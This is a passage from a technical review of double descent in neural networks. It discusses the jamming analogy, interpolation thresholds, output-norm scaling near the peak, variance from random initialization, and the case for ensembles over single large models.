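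The peak can also occur where N is much larger than P. Moss, Orfi and colleagues (2026), in *Double descent*, trained networks to reproduce the quantum state of a chain of 12 magnetic spins, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the 4,096 patterns of up and down spins. When they trained on the 3,072 patterns with the largest amplitudes, test error peaked at roughly 100,000 parameters, about 33 per example. The loss was based on squared error, so counting equations would suggest N ≥ P, which does not explain a factor of 33. When they chose the training patterns at random, the peak was lower and occurred in smaller networks.

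Moss and colleagues consider their results consistent with jamming, because the variation in test error between random starts was largest near the threshold. But some of their results fit the theory poorly. For spins in a strong magnetic field, the training loss stopped improving at about 20,000 parameters, while test error kept rising until about 400,000. The peak and the limit of fitting also occurred at different sizes when they used fewer training patterns. These results are not a clean test of N\*, because they define the threshold as the size where training loss reaches its lowest value, which need not be zero. They do show that for losses other than the hinge loss, "the size at which the network fits the data" can be too vague to locate a peak.

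Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the interpolation threshold of two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs, trained with a vanishingly small L2 penalty. With d inputs, the output of such a network depends on the weights only through a symmetric d × d matrix, which has about d²/2 independent entries. The threshold depends on the teacher's width, the label noise and, up to a certain point, the student's width. In their simulations with noisy labels, test error peaked at the threshold. The derivation uses unproved simplifications from statistical physics, but its predictions closely matched gradient descent.

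With d = 100, clean labels and a teacher with at least 100 hidden units, the threshold is 5,000 examples whether the student has 10,000 parameters or 100,000. In this case, counting effective parameters gives the right answer, as Advani and colleagues proposed. But if the teacher has only a few hidden units, the threshold for the same wide students falls to about 2,500. The threshold therefore depends on the rule behind the data as well as on the network, which supports the jamming side of the dispute. However, a simpler rule lowers the number of examples at the threshold here, whereas structure in the MNIST digits raised it.

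### Spheres or ellipses

Physicists group transitions into universality classes, whose members follow the same power laws near the transition even though their details differ. Jammed spheres form one such class. When two touching spheres slide sideways past each other, their centres move apart, so H_p curves downward in every direction. This raises the lower limit on N_Δ to N, which is also the upper limit, so spheres jam with exactly N_Δ = N, a condition physicists call isostatic. Ellipses jam with fewer contacts because they can also rotate, which may push them closer together and gives H_p some upward curvature.

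By this test, deep networks resemble packings of ellipses, since N_Δ/N was 0.75 for random labels and 0.5 for digits. The Hessian supports this too, because Geiger and colleagues found that just below N\*, H₀ had the same kind of spectrum as in ellipse packings, with N − N_Δ zero eigenvalues, then a gap, then a continuous band of positive eigenvalues.

In *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018) reached a different conclusion for some shallow networks. In their simulations, the networks followed the same power laws as jammed spheres whenever jamming was isostatic. Their equations showed how a network with several hidden units can reduce to the same scaling as a single perceptron. According to Annesi and colleagues, the models in this class include networks with separate inputs for each hidden unit and several choices of activation function.

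The two findings are compatible, because the deep networks were not isostatic. It remains unexplained why some networks reach N_Δ = N and others stay below it. Depth may explain the difference, but the networks also differ in whether hidden units share inputs. The jump experiments on random data used at least two hidden layers, so they do not distinguish between these explanations.

The power laws are a stricter test than the count. Near N\*, the number of examples with a small shortfall Δ grows as Δ^θ, and the number that exceed their margin by a small amount g grows as g^(−γ) as g shrinks. Geiger and colleagues measured θ ≈ 0.3 and γ ≈ 0.2 for ReLU networks, compared with 0.42 and 0.41 for spheres. The stability condition they quote for spheres, γ ≥ (1 − θ)/2, would require γ to be at least 0.35 when θ = 0.3, so the sphere theory cannot apply unchanged.

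But members of one class should share the same exponents, and the exponents changed to 0.2 and 0.16 when tanh replaced ReLU. The fits cover only about two powers of ten, so the differences could partly reflect the small size of the networks. In packings, power laws of this kind are associated with avalanches, in which a small push rearranges many contacts at once. Geiger and colleagues suggest that networks near N\* may learn in similar bursts, with many examples becoming satisfied or unsatisfied together, but they had not yet tested this.

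## Why test error spikes at the jamming point and falls in larger networks

Training mistakes cannot explain why test error peaks at N\*, because networks just below N\* misclassify only a few training examples and networks just above it fit them all. In *Scaling description of generalization*, Geiger and colleagues attribute the peak to the size of the trained network's output, and the fall in larger networks to the randomness of the starting weights. Both explanations are scaling arguments rather than proofs, but they predict exponents that experiments can check.

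### How the output grows near N\*

A network can meet the hinge loss's margin of 1 by scaling up its output f. For example, multiplying by 100 turns an output of 0.01 on the correct side into 1. So how hard a margin is to meet depends on its ratio to the typical size of the output, ‖f‖, which is the root mean square of f over the images.

Suppose training held ‖f‖ fixed. A larger relative margin m = 1/‖f‖ would then need more parameters, and for small m the threshold should rise in a straight line:

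threshold ≈ N\* + B × m

where B is a constant. A network with N slightly above N\* can therefore reach a relative margin of at most (N − N\*)/B. In ordinary training ‖f‖ is free, so gradient descent can still bring the loss to zero by enlarging the output until

‖f‖ ≈ B/(N − N\*)

A network 1% above N\* needs an output ten times as large as a network 10% above it.

On 10,000 MNIST digits, Geiger and colleagues found that the squared norm scaled as (N − N\*)⁻², as predicted. But they tuned N\* until the curves were straight, which makes a power law easier to find. Training time also limits how large ‖f‖ gets. After short training it levels off as N approaches N\*, and longer training lets it rise further. With cross-entropy loss, the output keeps growing for as long as training continues, so any practical run shows only a blurred peak.

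The straight-line step is known to hold for the perceptron but is an assumption for deep networks. The argument has a bigger gap between the norm and the test error. Multiplying every output by 100 doesn't change their signs, so it doesn't change any classifications. The test error depends on how far the decision boundary, where f = 0, moves from one trained network to another. That distance is roughly the variation in f divided by the steepness of f, and scaling up the output increases both by the same factor. Geiger and colleagues did find that the variation peaks at N\*, but they infer the boundary's behaviour there rather than deriving it. They also note that perceptrons have a cusp in test error at jamming even though theorists usually hold the perceptron's norm fixed, so a peak does not require a diverging norm.

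### Why larger networks do better

When gradient descent takes a step on one example, the network's output on other inputs changes too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives the size of that change for each pair of inputs. In a network with hidden layers of width h, the kernel adds up contributions from h neurons per layer, each with random starting weights. By the central limit theorem, the sum differs from its average by about 1/√h. At fixed depth, the number of parameters N grows as h², so this difference scales as N^(−1/4). Training changes the kernel by only about 1/h, or N^(−1/2), so in wide networks the random starting weights affect the kernel more than training does.

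The N^(−1/4) variation carries over to the trained output and shifts the decision boundary by a similar amount. If the average boundary is close to the best one, test error is near its minimum, and a small shift in either direction raises it in proportion to the square of the shift. The excess error should therefore fall as N^(−1/2). Sixteen times as many parameters would halve the shift and cut the excess error to a quarter.

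For networks with five hidden layers trained on the ten-component digits, Geiger and colleagues fitted

test error ≈ 0.054 + 6.4N^(−1/2) − 49N^(−3/4)

The last term is a correction for networks that are not yet very large.

| N | Leading term | Correction | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 6.4% | −4.9% | 6.9% |
| 10⁵ | 2.0% | −0.9% | 6.6% |
| 10⁶ | 0.64% | −0.15% | 5.9% |

At 10,000 parameters the correction cancels three quarters of the leading term. The formula rises with N up to about 17,000 parameters, so it cannot describe the descent just after the peak. The large correction comes from the steepness of the output, which they fitted as 2.1 + 51N^(−1/4). The second term of this fit is supposed to be negligible in large networks, but it exceeds the first until N reaches about 350,000.

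When they let the exponents vary, the gap between single networks and an average of 20 fell as N^(−0.42) rather than N^(−0.5). Their corrected formula for that gap has a slope of about −0.42 near a million parameters, so the discrepancy is not serious. The excess error grew as the 2.5th power of the boundary displacement rather than the square, though they call this fit sloppy. They got a cleaner result by fixing N at 16,000 and varying the number n of networks they averaged. The displacement then fell as 1/√n and the excess error as 1/n, which supports the quadratic relationship without relying on any power of N.

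### Averaging networks

If the starting weights cause the excess error, averaging the outputs of networks with different starting weights should remove it. Averaging 20 networks made the MNIST test error nearly flat beyond N\*. This result is better evidence than the fitted exponents because it doesn't depend on the form of a fitted curve. These runs used the whole training set at every step, so the starting weights were the only source of randomness.

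Geiger and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the threshold lay between 24 and 28 filters per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters averaged 67% to 72% accuracy. Ensembles of 20 networks with 64 filters reached 80.7%, compared with about 77.5% for the widest single networks. If the number of weights grows as the square of the number of filters, such an ensemble has about as many weights as one network with 290 filters. The kernel argument explains why averaging helps, but not why ensembles of mid-sized networks beat ensembles of wide ones. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the way the NTK changes during training helps the smaller networks.

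They advise anyone with a fixed computing budget to train several networks a few times larger than N\* and average them. Networks of size N\* vary too much for averaging to lower the test error enough.

Early tests at equal parameter count supported this. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared one wide residual network with an ensemble of sixteen thinner ones on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. The single network reached 80.6% accuracy and the ensemble 82.52%. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that ensembles also gave the correct labels more probability than single networks of the same total size, even when that size was below the standard network's.

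The main theoretical objection comes from Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*. They divided a fixed total number of features among K networks, each with an untrained random first layer, and chose the best L2 penalty for each K. Under a Gaussian approximation for the features, they proved that test error always rises with K, so one large model is best. The increase is small while every model still has many more features than there are examples, because error then depends to leading order only on the total number of features.

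This result weakens the advice less than it seems to. Geiger and colleagues used no penalty, and a well-chosen penalty removes much of the variation that averaging would remove. Ruben and colleagues also found that ensembles come close to the best error over a wider range of penalties, which helps when tuning is difficult. Their theorem covers only models whose features never change, so it doesn't settle whether ensembles of networks that learn features can beat a single larger network. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, compared trained deep networks and found that ensembles performed about the same as larger single networks with the same number of parameters.

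Language models provide a test with both feature learning and tuned regularization. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (word fragments) and tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for each model size. The best values were up to about 30 times the standard value. Extrapolating from four sizes, they estimated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. For an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, they estimated a limit of 3.34 as the number of models grew, and an ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43. The limits are extrapolations, but the three-model result means that tuned regularization does not always make one large model the better choice.

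In the same experiments, Kim and colleagues got most of the benefit of averaging by varying only the order of the training data, or only the starting weights. Starting weights are therefore just one source of the variation that averaging removes, which complicates the explanation.

Two later studies also favour ensembles when data are scarce. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width at the same training budget, which is about 15% lower perplexity. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that earlier recipes for using more computation on fixed data could increase the loss, while their recipe with ensembles kept lowering it.

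### When the kernel changes during training

The N^(−1/4) argument assumes the kernel stays almost fixed, a regime called lazy training because each weight barely moves. In feature learning, the weights move enough to change what the hidden neurons respond to, and the kernel changes with them. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, moved between the two regimes by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant produces lazy training because tiny changes in the weights can then fit the data.

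On MNIST they varied this scale over eight powers of ten. In both regimes, the peak appeared at N\* and averaging 20 networks removed it. They also report variation of N^(−1/4) in both, but for a different reason in feature learning. There, the h neurons are a random sample from a distribution of possible neurons, so the sampling error is about 1/√h whether or not the neurons later change. For networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians have proved that this variation survives training.

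The kernel argument fails at the peak itself because the output grows as N approaches N\*, so the weights have to move far from their starting values. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart conclude that networks close to N\* are always in the feature-learning regime. The regime also affects the error that large networks approach. Lazy training usually did better in fully connected networks, and feature learning usually did better in convolutional ones. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks' test error fell roughly as P^(−1/2) with feature learning and P^(−1/3) with lazy training.

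In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) measured how far past the threshold the starting weights still affect test error. They trained ReLU networks to reproduce polynomials, using 20 datasets and 20 sets of starting weights for each setting. With few examples, a finite network did about as well as an infinitely wide one. Past a critical number of examples, variation between starting weights caused more than half the test error. That critical number grew only as the square root of the width h, or about N^(1/4) at fixed depth, where N is the number of parameters. Variation between starting weights can therefore cause most of the error even when N is far larger than the number of examples P and the network is far from the peak.

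The √h law is specific to this task, where the infinitely wide network's error falls as 1/P² and the variance falls as 1/h, so the two are equal when P is about √h. On most realistic tasks, error falls more slowly with P, so the variance should exceed it only at a larger P. Feature learning also increased the P at which this happened and reduced the variance, and lazy networks gained most from averaging. Atanasov and colleagues found similar patterns in residual networks on CIFAR-10.

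Ordinary kernel regression with each network's final NTK also reproduced the trained networks' test error. So a kernel can still describe these networks after feature learning, but it has to be the kernel that training produces, which the theory of infinitely wide lazy networks does not provide.

### What diverges at each peak

In Advani and Saxe's linear model, noise leaves a squared error of σ²/λ in the weight along a direction with eigenvalue λ. Averaging 1/λ over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, with zero eigenvalues left out of the sum, gives a total contribution per weight of

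- σ² × N/(P − N) for N below P
- σ² × P/(N − P) for N above P

The squared norm therefore grows as 1/|N − P|, and the norm as |N − P|^(−1/2). Geiger and colleagues give the norm's growth as |N − P|^(−2) for linear networks. The reciprocal of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue grows at that rate, which may explain the error. Between α = 0.9 and α = 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue falls about a hundredfold, but test error rises only about tenfold. The share of eigenvalues near the lower edge shrinks in proportion to |N − P|, which cancels one of the two powers of 1/|N − P|.

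| | Linear model, squared error | Deep network, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position | N = P | N = N\* |
| Squared norm near the peak | 1/\|N − P\| | 1/(N − N\*)², from above |
| Cause of the growth | Fitted noise | A margin that is barely reachable |
| Basis | Exact calculation | Scaling argument and a fit |

The two powers apply to different losses, so they are not competing predictions for the same network. A peak on clean data could have either cause. The hinge argument applies even without noise. The linear norm stays finite if there is no noise and the student can represent the whole rule, but MNIST digits with correct labels can still contain structure that a small network cannot represent, and in Advani and Saxe's account that structure acts as noise.

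### The linear peak as a phase transition

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, apply the theory of phase transitions to the linear model. They train it by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random subset of the examples at each step. For very large N and P, they replace the many interacting weights with one typical weight, whose changes depend on noise and on its own past values. Their formulas for the final test error agree with Advani and Saxe's, including the effect of the starting weights, and they add a description of the approach to the peak.

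Near the threshold N = P, the final test error grows as |1 − N/P|^(−1), and the time needed to reach it grows as |1 − N/P|^(−2). Halving the distance to the threshold therefore doubles the error and quadruples the time. Exactly at the threshold, the error keeps growing as the square root of training time. After rescaling, the simulated error curves for different N/P matched a single predicted curve. An L2 penalty limits the peak to a height proportional to the inverse square root of the penalty's strength, so a penalty 100 times weaker gives a peak ten times higher.

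Yang and colleagues found the same square-root growth at N = P in models with fixed random features and no label noise. In these models, the growth comes entirely from differences between random sets of features. Averaging enough models suppresses it, which makes much longer training worthwhile for some tasks. Here overtraining and sensitivity to the random features are the same effect, which connects Advani and Saxe's explanation of the peak with Geiger's.

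The "broken ergodicity" in Li and Goldenfeld's title refers to memory of the starting point. The effect of a small push to the weights fades completely below the threshold, while above it a fraction (N − P)/N of the effect is permanent. They compare this with a superconductor, where a current persists after the voltage is removed, and argue that this "rigidity" lets large models fit noise without much harm. But the fraction is the relative size of Advani and Saxe's frozen subspace, where the student learns neither the noise nor the rule. Rigidity therefore limits the damage from noise in this model, but it cannot explain why very large networks predict well.

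Li and Goldenfeld use jamming only as an analogy for training error reaching zero at the threshold. In their model, training error falls smoothly to zero, and they don't derive the jump in unsatisfied examples that Geiger and colleagues measured. They expect that other networks may follow different power laws, and they know of no demonstration that different models behave the same way near the threshold.

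Huang and Deng make a similar distinction in their November 2026 review. They regard the peak as rigorously understood for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, where the variance diverges as the data's correlation matrix becomes singular. For deep nonlinear networks, they write that "a complete theoretical characterization remains elusive", though they still consider the comparison with phase transitions useful.
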